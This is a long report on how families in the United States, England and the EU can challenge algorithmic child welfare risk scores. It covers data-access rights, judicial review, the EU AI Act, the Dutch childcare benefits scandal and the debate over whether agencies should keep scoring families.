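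The agency can object that the score is irrelevant, because the judge must decide whether the child lacks proper care now. This objection is strong if the agency does not rely on the score in court. The family's lawyer might reply that the records could reveal a mistake that later reports repeat, or show that the investigation began because of a disability. The judge could allow disclosure but remove details that identify the caller or reveal a relative's medical treatment.

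Agencies may resist discovery even after a child has died. In one case (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 2025), the administrator of a dead child's estate alleged that a child protection agency had received at least three reports and failed to protect him. The administrator asked for information about the agency's investigations, and the agency sought a court order to block the request.

Families rarely get to dispute the score. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer, told ABA Journal that her organisation knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score. Families who find a mistake in the data may also be unable to get it corrected. An analysis of Allegheny's tool by the ACLU and its research partner found no mechanism for amending past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations.

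No American court appears to have published a ruling on whether a family can see its child welfare risk score, or whether an agency can lawfully use one. Child protection cases are usually confidential and many trial judges' orders are never published, so a judge may have decided either question without the public knowing. Parents also have little reason to spend months arguing about a screening score when they are trying to get a child home.

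The closest well-known ruling is a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company that made the tool kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said the score could not determine the sentence. It also noted that Eric Loomis could check much of the information behind his score, because it came from public records and his own answers. A parent's lawyer could cite that point to argue that a family should at least see the facts the model used. The agency could cite the same ruling to argue that it can keep the formula secret as long as a person makes the decision.

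## How can a family challenge a score in the UK and the EU?

Parents in England have a general right to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which most American parents lack. But England has no dedicated appeal against a risk score, so a parent has to combine her data rights with complaint procedures and court claims designed for other purposes. UK data protection law applies across the UK, while the complaint and court routes described here are those in England.

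In the invented example, a social worker's software changed a mother's words from "I wouldn't leave her with my brother when he's been drinking" to "I would". Suppose the council has since opened a section 47 enquiry, and a manager's remark makes the mother suspect that the council also used software to score her family.

| Route | Usual time | What it can achieve | Does it reach the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
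| Request for personal data | One month, or three if complex | Copies of the records | Yes, if the council stored it and no exemption applies |
| Correction | One month, or three if complex | Accurate facts, passed on to others who hold the record | Mostly the facts behind it |
| Children Act complaint | 10 to 20 working days at the first stage, 25 to 65 at the second | An apology, a new assessment or a change of practice | Only as part of how the council behaved |
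| Ombudsman | Often several months | Recommendations, including a payment | Only as part of how the council behaved |
| Information regulator | A reply or progress report within three months | Orders to comply with data protection law, and fines | Yes, if the council misused or withheld data |
| Judicial review | She must claim promptly, within three months at most | A court order cancelling the decision | Yes, if the score affected the decision |
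| Family court | 26 weeks for care proceedings | Disclosure of evidence, and a ruling on the care order | Only if it is relevant to the case |

### Seeing and correcting the record

The mother can request her data for free, without giving a reason. She should name what she wants, including the transcript, the audio, any score or ranking and the facts behind it. The council only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. If the software displayed a score without saving it, the council may have no record of it.

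The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the council withhold social work records if releasing them would be likely to harm its work by causing someone serious physical or mental harm. The council can also usually withhold the identity of a neighbour who made a report. If a parent asks on a child's behalf for information about whether the child has been abused or may be at risk of abuse, the council can also refuse if disclosure would not be in the child's best interests.

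A child's risk score fits that last description almost exactly. The mother is therefore more likely to obtain data about herself, such as the remark about her brother, than her daughter's score. The exemptions apply only as far as they are needed, so the council should normally remove the sensitive passages and release the rest.

Once she finds the false sentence, she can ask the council to correct it. The council must also tell anyone who received the wrong version, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty matters because the error has spread from the transcript to the assessment and the conference report. She can ask the council to stop using the sentence while it checks, but the council may keep using it if it needs the information to protect her daughter's rights.

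Opinions are harder to correct than facts. If the social worker wrote that the mother "minimises risk", the council can keep this as an accurate record of what the social worker thought, with a note that the mother disagrees. Scores are hard to correct for the same reason. If the software applied the right weights to the right facts, the score is an accurate record of the model's output, even if the family is safe. The mother will do better to correct the facts and ask the council to recalculate the score. She can also object to the scoring, but the council may continue if it shows compelling grounds, and protecting a child will often qualify.

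### Complaints to the council, the ombudsman and the regulator

The Children Act 1989 gives parents a three-stage complaints procedure. A manager first tries to resolve the complaint. If that fails, an investigator examines it alongside an independent person. The parents can then ask for a review panel, which should meet within 30 working days. The procedure covers assessments and support for children in need. Complaints about section 47 enquiries usually go through the council's ordinary complaints procedure, which varies by council. A council can pause a complaint if it would interfere with court proceedings.

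The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman looks for fault in how the council acted. It does not replace a social worker's judgement with its own, and it generally cannot examine matters that a court has already considered. The mother's most promising complaint is that nobody checked the AI draft, or that the council ignored her correction. The ombudsman could recommend a fresh assessment without deciding whether a model had ranked her family correctly. Councils do not have to accept its recommendations, though they almost always do.

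She can also complain to the council under data protection law if it mishandles her data. According to the National Law Review, organisations must now acknowledge such complaints within 30 days and resolve them without undue delay. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, can order a council to release or correct data, but it cannot stop a section 47 enquiry or award compensation, which she would have to seek in court.

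### Judicial review and the duty to inquire

In a judicial review, a High Court judge examines whether a public body, such as a council, acted lawfully. The judge can cancel a decision and order the council to decide again. Judicial review can cover even the first steps of a child protection case. In 2013, the High Court found that Haringey, a London council, had acted unlawfully when it opened a section 47 enquiry after an anonymous referral and collected information about the family without the parents' consent.

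One legal argument that fits risk scores well is that officials must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to answer the legal question before them. It comes from a 1976 case in which the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time without teachers' cooperation, but had not found out whether it could.

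Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty should extend to the software. If an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, officials should ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, and their inquiries should be more thorough the more they rely on it. A manager who opened an enquiry mainly because of a score, without knowing how often the model was wrong, would be open to this challenge.

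The standard is hard to meet, however, because officials have wide freedom to decide how much to find out, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies heavily on the system. If the manager would have opened the enquiry anyway because of what the mother supposedly said about her brother, the argument about the score will probably fail. The mother could still argue that the council acted on a false record it could easily have checked.

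The three-month limit for judicial review normally runs from the decision, and a request for personal data can take just as long, so a parent who waits for the data may miss the deadline. A parent considering judicial review should get legal advice at once and have her lawyer ask for the documents in a letter before the claim. Legal aid depends partly on her income, and if she loses she may have to pay some of the council's legal costs.

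### What the family court would do with a score

If the council applies for a care order, the mother gets legal aid whatever her income. Her lawyer can ask the judge to order disclosure of the recording, the draft and any score. The judge will want to know why each one matters, which is easier to show for the recording because the council is relying on what she supposedly said.

A score alone would be weak evidence against the mother. In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords held that a court can find future harm likely only on the basis of proven facts. A 23 percent rate of later removals among families with similar records does not prove anything about this mother. But the rule gives her no right to have the score examined if the council proves its case with other evidence.

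### When a human takes the decision outside the automated rules

The UK's special rules on automated decisions apply only if software makes the decision more or less alone. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely banned such decisions when they had legal or similarly significant effects. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (DUAA) replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

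Under the new rules, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest the decision

These safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to the change in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. It warned that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decisions use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. In children's social care, a model that used a mother's mental health records could therefore make a significant decision on its own only if she gave explicit consent or narrow legal conditions were met. Police and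 benefits records are not special category data in themselves, so a model that used only those might not be subject to the stricter rule.

The four safeguards apply only if a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement". If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is not solely automated, even if the score had a large influence. The Act requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour. It also lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

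LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils written with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. If software recommends closing 80 referrals and a supervisor approves the whole list in a minute, a court would probably find no meaningful human involvement. If a social worker reads the referral, phones the school and then looks at the score, the decision is almost certainly hers. Most real cases will fall between these two examples, and the evidence on Allegheny and Douglas County suggests that workers who think for themselves may still be unable to check a score.

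The ICO published draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A council can use the guidance to help design its procedure, but a parent can't learn from it what happened in her case. The council should keep a record of what the reviewer read, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed with the software. Without that record, a parent has little chance of showing that the human review was a formality.

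The new safeguards probably do not help the mother in the invented example, because a manager opened the enquiry and a transcription tool does not make decisions. Her rights to see and correct the record are more useful to her, because they apply however automated the decision was.

### Equality and privacy after the Bridges case

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that use unlawful for reasons that could also apply to a child protection score.

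Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with private and family life only under sufficiently clear rules. The police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A council might have the same problem if it has no written policy on which families it scores, from which records and for what purpose. The court also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, partly because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not interfere with people's privacy rights.

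The court's third reason was that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities. They pointed out that an officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not release details of its training data. The court found this understandable, but said it did not relieve the police of their own duty.

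*Bridges* is more useful to families than the American equality cases because nobody had to prove that the software was biased. A parent would need only to show that the council bought or built a model without properly checking it for bias. But the judges did not forbid facial recognition, and they considered the interference with Bridges's own privacy proportionate. A council that lost a similar case could test its model, write a policy and start using it again.

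A parent who has suffered discrimination herself can also sue under the Equality Act 2010, usually within six months. She can challenge a rule that puts her group at a particular disadvantage even if the council did not intend to discriminate, which a claimant under the main American race laws cannot do. The council then has to justify the rule as a proportionate way to protect children. Poverty is not a protected characteristic under the Act, so a model that mainly flags poor families is harder to challenge.

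### The November 2026 guidance

On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education and the health department published *AI in social care*, the government's first guidance on AI to cover both children's and adult services in England. The guidance is mainly for councils. It is non-statutory, so a council does not break the law merely by departing from it. The Department for Education describes it as a foundation for further resources. It comes with a quick guide for practitioners.

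*New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), an announcement by the Department of Health and Social Care, says the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In it, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, says organisations "must take responsibility" for governing, implementing and supporting the use of AI. A parent could quote this if a council tried to blame a false statement on the supplier or on one social worker.

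The announcement promotes AI for transcribing and summarising notes, translation, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. It does not mention risk scores, whether staff should tell families they have used AI, or how a family could challenge the result. The Department for Education's 2024 guidance on data analytics tools, also non-statutory, does advise councils to allow challenges. A parent can cite either document in a complaint as evidence of good practice but cannot enforce it as a right.

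The new guidance followed the Department for Education's call for evidence, *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026), which ran from 9 March to 1 May 2026. The call had 23 questions for councils and frontline service providers. Its definition of AI includes systems that generate predictions, but its examples are transcription tools, assistants and chatbots. None of the questions covers how a family can complain, correct an error or obtain a remedy. Families appear only indirectly, in a question about whether councils consulted citizens before adopting a tool.

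The last three questions concern "single views", which show a worker one child's data from many services. The department lists 14 possible sources, including police, housing, benefits, domestic abuse services and hospitals. A single view assembles much of the data a model would need to produce a score, though it is not itself a score. Open-ended questions about risk could have drawn out evidence on redress, but the department only asked people who use the tools, rather than those in the records.

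The number of councils that score families is uncertain. CYP Now's *AI in children's services* reports a survey in which 22 percent of the councils using or exploring AI used predictive systems, but that figure covers all council services. The suppliers' trade body techUK told the department that AI in children's social care is still at an exploratory stage. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports that keeping professional judgement central was a "red line" for the practitioners the department brought together between June and October 2026.

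Others want binding rules before predictive tools spread. In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, the family barrister Baljinder Bath (2026) calls for stronger legal and procedural safeguards and warns of "significant and often irreversible damage", particularly to marginalised groups. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, found the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It said that some people harmed by AI will not be able to get redress because there are many regulators and no body coordinating them. The mother's seven routes illustrate this, since each deals with part of her problem and none was designed to examine a score, the underlying record and the resulting decision together.

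### When a score is itself a decision in EU law

The EU has kept the original Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A child protection agency appears able to avoid the article, as in Britain, by having a person decide.

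In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid the rules, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not produced.

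A child protection case in an EU country would be close to SCHUFA if a company scored families for the agency and staff investigated almost every family above a cut-off. The investigation would also have to affect the family significantly enough, which seems likely. The comparison is weaker if the agency calculates the score itself, because the family can then ask one body about both the score and the decision. It is weaker still if staff often depart from the score. Denmark's tool influenced some social workers' ratings in its pilot, but that may not amount to drawing strongly on the score.

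Even if a family won this argument, the scoring could continue if a national law authorised it, with safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the result, and with stricter conditions for health data. British courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the court issued it after the UK had left the EU.

In its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be.

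This could help a parent find an error. The mother in the earlier example, who had another family's referral on her record, would learn that one fewer referral would have kept her below the cut-off.

Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. The organisation must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The same approach would suit a record containing a child's disclosure or a caller's name, although EU countries can also pass laws restricting access to protect other people. The ruling helps only if the score falls under Article 22, so a parent may first have to use SCHUFA to show that it does.

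### Does the EU AI Act cover child protection triage?

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use. The list does not name child protection screening, but it covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public services and benefits. A score used to decide which families receive a support service would probably qualify. A score used to decide whom to investigate fits the wording badly, because an investigation is not a service or benefit that a family can be eligible for.

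The list covers police use more clearly, since it includes systems that police, or others on their behalf, use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A tool like the one Bristol and the local police built to score children's risk of sexual exploitation could therefore be high-risk in the EU, while a similar tool run by a social services department alone might not be.

For systems on the list, Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the software's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike GDPR Article 22, this right applies even if a human made the decision with the software's help, so it would close the largest gap for families. Other provisions require authorities to assess such a system's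 effect on fundamental rights before using it and to tell people that it is in use.

Families will have to wait for most of this. The duties for listed high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so families probably cannot rely on it sooner. Public authorities using systems that were already in service may have until August 2030 to comply.

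One part of the Act, a ban on "social scoring", has applied since February 2025. Social scoring includes rating people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of an authority that profiles families to find children at risk, using the parents' behaviour in several areas of life, and removes children even over minor matters such as missed medical appointments. The guidelines are not binding, and an agency that used a score only to decide whom to visit would have a much stronger defence.

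## What would effective recourse require, and should families be scored at all?

Existing law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU gives families only partial ways to challenge a risk score. A complete remedy would have seven parts: notice, access to the score and its data, correction, reconsideration, a pause on action where that is safe, compensation, and a collective route for faults that affect many families. Agencies have a serious practical objection to each part.

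### Notice and access

If a score influenced the decision to investigate a family, the agency could tell the parents so after the investigation ends and give them the score, the facts behind it and someone to contact. Waiting until then reduces the danger that a violent parent will silence a witness. If the danger continues after the investigation, a manager could delay the notice for a fixed period and record the reason, so that the delay doesn't become permanent by default.

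Notifying families whose referrals the agency closed is harder to justify. Allegheny's screeners close about half of their referrals, and those parents would learn from a letter that someone had reported them. That could frighten a safe family or lead an abusive father to look for the caller. A public description of the tool, with a right to ask about one's own score, would be a better compromise.

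When a low score helps to close a referral about a child in danger, nobody may find out, and a small child cannot complain. The teacher or nurse who made the referral could complain if the agency told professionals when it closed their referrals and let them ask a more senior person to review the decision. This right might have helped the nursery in Tsu, which asked for a visit but did not get one before the four-year-old girl died.

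Other people's privacy limits what the agency can show a parent. If removing names would leave too little to check, a lawyer or independent advocate could read the full record for the parent. She would have to trust someone who could not tell her everything, and the agency would have to pay for the service. But without an arrangement like this, nobody on her side could check the full record.

### Correction and reconsideration

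If staff remove the other family's referral from the invented mother's case file but not from the database the model uses, the next score will count it again. The agency would therefore have to correct the database, tell everyone who received the incorrect record, recalculate the score and identify any decisions that relied on the old one.

Agencies need to keep a record of what workers knew at the time, especially if a child later dies. They may also fear that parents will use corrections to remove true but unwelcome facts. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither requires the model to keep using incorrect information. The agency can keep the original entry, mark it as wrong and exclude it from future scores. If the facts are in dispute, the entry can stay with a note of the parent's objection until someone has checked them.

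Someone must then reconsider the decision. This person needs the authority to reverse it and enough time to read the records, and should have had no part in the original decision. Judging the case before looking at the score would help, since a reviewer who only checks the software's arithmetic will miss most mistakes.

Understaffed agencies will object that reviews take too much staff time. Suppose a county investigates 6,000 families a year, 5 percent of them ask for a review, and each review takes three hours. That is 900 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. If half of the families asked, the county would need more than five full-time reviewers, although so many requests would also suggest that something was wrong with its decisions.

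A review will often come too late to prevent an unnecessary visit. It can still overturn an unsupported finding, end services the family does not need and stop the same mistake from raising the next score.

### Pausing action when a child may be in danger

If parents could halt an investigation by disputing a score, abusers would do so. A dispute should therefore never delay seeing a child who may be in immediate danger. Many errors are quick to check. For example, a worker can compare the names and dates of birth on a disputed referral before leaving the office.

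While an agency checks the facts behind a disputed score, it could often hold off on sharing the score with other organisations or closing a case because the score is low. It could also postpone a removal if the child is safe for now. A manager should judge that from current information about the child, because the score cannot show whether the child is safe. After an emergency removal, the agency could check the records before the first court hearing.

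### Compensation and faults that affect many families

Agencies might become reluctant to investigate if they had to pay every family whose children turned out to be safe. A rule based on fault would reduce that risk. The agency would owe nothing for a reasonable investigation that found no abuse, but it would pay if it ignored a correction or relied on a record it should have known was wrong. Proving what the mistake caused would still be hard, because several people make decisions between a family's score and a child's removal.

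Individual complaints are a poor way to find software faults, because each family sees only its own case. After the fault in Allegheny's tool, researchers calculated the correct scores. The same calculation could identify families who were investigated after a mistaken flag, and referrals that were closed but deserved another look. The law could require an agency that finds such a fault to search for the affected families and reopen their cases. It could also let a regulator order this if the agency refused.

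Reopening thousands of cases would take staff away from children who need help now. The agency could start with children still in care, and with children at home whose scores were too low. It could then offer the other families a review instead of reopening every case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, families harmed by false accusations of benefit fraud have waited many years for redress. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for errors and fraud. The algorithm did not assess whether children were safe, and child protection agencies did not use it to decide on removals. But the accusations left families in debt, and those debts may have led to children being removed.

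Strict recovery rules caused much of the harm. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the national statistics office CBS, explains that the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature. The authority also refused suitable repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. Investigators sometimes targeted whole groups, so innocent parents could come under suspicion without doing anything unusual.

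The two main counts of children from affected families who went into care both appear in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, led by Mariëtte Hamer.

| Source | Children | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | 2,090 | Estimated compulsory placements from January 2015 to June 2022 |
| Justice ministry | 3,532 | Court-authorised placements, including some with the other parent or relatives |

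Neither count includes voluntary placements. The ministry's data also lack dates, so some of the 3,532 children it counted may have left home before the tax authority wronged their parents.

Affected families were on average four times as likely as others to have a child under court-ordered supervision or guardianship, according to the justice inspectorate, Inspectie JenV (2023). But the statistics office found that they already had more of these measures before the authority wronged them, which it attributed to differences such as lower incomes and more single parents. When it then compared just under 5,000 affected parents with similar families over three years, it found no evidence that the scandal had led to additional child protection measures.

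That is weaker than evidence of no effect. In January 2023 the office corrected three headings in its publications without changing its conclusions (Inspectie JenV 2023, addendum). One heading had stated that being wronged did not increase the chance of a child protection measure. The study also covered these measures in general, not just placements, and had no data on whether a family owed €1,500 or €50,000.

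Small effects would also have been hard to detect. Suppose that in two groups of 5,000 families each, 4 percent would normally have a measure, and the scandal raised this to 4.5 percent in one group. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, which is 25 families. Across 40,000 families, roughly the number the state has compensated, the same increase would affect 200.

Hamer's commission reached a different conclusion after formal interviews with 35 children and 64 parents, discussions with experts and a review of case files. The commission found it plausible that many of the placements would not have happened without the debts, or if someone had stabilised the family's finances sooner. Professionals had often failed to recognise debt as a cause of the family's problems. The commission could explain from its interviews how debt led to a removal, but it could not determine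 how often this happened because it had no comparison group. The scandal probably contributed to some removals, but nobody has established how many.

### Dutch redress in 2026

The state had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 and completed nearly all its main assessments of parents' claims, according to Dutch Senate papers (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 60 percent of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000, and the average payment was about €40,400.

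The compensation formula appears in Eerste Kamer (2025). Parents receive the amount wrongly reclaimed, another 25 percent for financial harm, and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted. For example, a parent who wrongly repaid €20,000 and had problems for ten years would receive:

€20,000 + €5,000 + (20 × €500) = €35,000

This formula gives nothing extra to a parent whose child went into care. Parents can claim additional damages separately. According to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, these can include compensation for an exceptionally severe event in the family. Eligible children receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age. One of these children told Hamer's commission that €8,000 was nowhere near enough to rebuild a life.

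The government aims to make an offer to every parent entitled to additional damages by the end of 2027, but it may miss this target. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH, the foundation handling most of these claims, was settling about 300 a month in September but needed to settle at least 675. Parents can get an offer within a month through a government website, about three times as fast as through SGH, but four in five choose SGH, where they can tell their story. In a letter in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the responsible minister says slow decisions on objections also cause delay.

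Flat payments have drawn the opposite criticism. In July the finance ministry responded to press reports that it may have overcompensated some parents (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Fixed sums are quicker to pay because officials do not have to calculate each family's losses, but they inevitably give some families too much and others too little. In October the government proposed a law with clearer steps and deadlines for support from local councils (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

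Money also cannot reverse a long separation. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose two daughters spent more than ten years in foster care. The parents regained custody after many legal proceedings, but the girls had built lives with their foster family and did not go home right away. An estimated 5 percent of the removed children have returned to their parents. Many of the others are now adults, so the figure does not show how many returns the authorities refused.

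Many families want someone to re-examine the removals, but a state commission on removals was not reassessing individual files as of September 2026. The responsible minister said she had not made a final decision. Some young people also want to correct their files because they fear false information will count against them when they become parents. Hamer's 2025 report notes that professionals tend to see such a file as a risk.

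The courts may now offer these children more. A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children in a ruling published on 25 November 2026, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questions to the government by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

### Why four agencies abandoned their tools

Some agencies have stopped using predictive tools or cancelled them before launch. Researchers from the Data Justice Lab and the Carnegie UK Trust, who studied such cancellations, wrote in The MJ that harm from automated systems rarely leads to much public debate. In the four cases below, the authorities did not publicly cite families' complaints as the reason.

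| Place | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2015 | A planned study that would score newborns | The minister considered it unethical to observe high-risk children without helping them |
| Illinois, 2017 | Rapid Safety Feedback | The agency's director said it was not predicting much |
| Hackney, London, 2019 | A pilot that profiled families | The council said it had not produced the expected benefits |
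| Oregon, 2022 | A hotline screening score | The agency wanted to reduce disparities in investigations |

Officials in New Zealand planned to score babies and wait two years to see whether the predictions came true. Anne Tolley, the social development minister, objected that children were not "lab rats". The study never began, so there were no scores for families to challenge.

The Illinois software had accuracy problems. It gave thousands of children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury, yet failed to flag some children who died. Hackney had problems with data quality. Journalists and campaigners had criticised the council's profiling, but the council had not told families about it, so they had little opportunity to object.

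Oregon announced its decision a few weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation into Allegheny's similar tool. A US senator had also raised concerns. The agency replaced its model with a Structured Decision Making checklist, so workers still used an algorithm.

Outside criticism may have influenced these decisions even where officials gave other reasons. The lack of complaints from families is weak evidence that the tools treated them fairly, because most families did not know their scores.

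### Should agencies keep scoring families?

Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who led the development of Allegheny's tool, want to keep and improve predictive models. In *Emerging Insights*, a CELCIS webinar with both researchers, Putnam-Hornstein discussed why they build tools for frontline workers. A score can draw attention to a history that a busy screener would miss.

Critics can reply that a more accurate score does little good if the agency has nothing useful to offer the family. The Colorado trial is the best evidence against this, though it is not conclusive. The case for keeping a tool is therefore strongest when the agency measures what happens to children and gives families a way to correct mistakes.

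Others would use data to offer voluntary help instead of starting investigations. Allegheny's Hello Baby programme does this for families with new babies, and Vaithianathan supports it too. A mistaken offer of support does much less harm than a mistaken investigation.

However, parents may not feel free to refuse help from an organisation linked to child protection. Hamer's commission found that some Dutch parents agreed to "voluntary" placements after professionals warned that refusal would lead to compulsory ones. A separate organisation could offer the help, withhold the scores from investigators and keep no record of refusals. Even then, some parents whose children are in danger would decline, so the child protection agency would still need to investigate serious allegations. If the programme had enough places for every new parent, it would not need scores.

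Bath argues for a pause on predictive AI in England until there are stronger legal, evaluative and procedural safeguards. When the Department for Education opened its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children’s social care* (2026), it acknowledged that it knew little about how councils were using these technologies, and this lack of information supports her case. A pause could also give councils time to meet the kind of conditions that Foundations' *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children’s Social Care* sets out for justifiable use.

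A pause could deprive children of a useful tool and stop the trials that would show whether it works. Researchers could still test accuracy on old records, but they could not learn from these how workers would respond to a score. Scoring current families without showing anyone the results would raise the same objection that ended New Zealand's study. A sensible pause would therefore allow independently supervised trials, with notice and recourse for families, and its terms would state what evidence would end it.

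Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, rejects scoring as part of her argument for abolishing the current child welfare system. She argues that the system polices poor and Black families and that better prediction would extend its reach. Virginia Eubanks argues that scoring tools profile the poor, and suggests asking whether people would tolerate them if they targeted families who were not poor.

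The main problem with ending scoring but changing nothing else is that investigations would continue. If Allegheny's tool did help to narrow the racial gap in screening, removing it could widen the gap again. Roberts's broader proposal avoids this objection by seeking far fewer investigations and more support for families, but someone would still have to find and protect children in serious danger.

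That does not always require a score. Since the death in Tsu, for example, Mie Prefecture has required at least monthly checks on children at home who do not attend nursery or school. Parents can understand that rule, and a supervisor can easily see whether staff have followed it.
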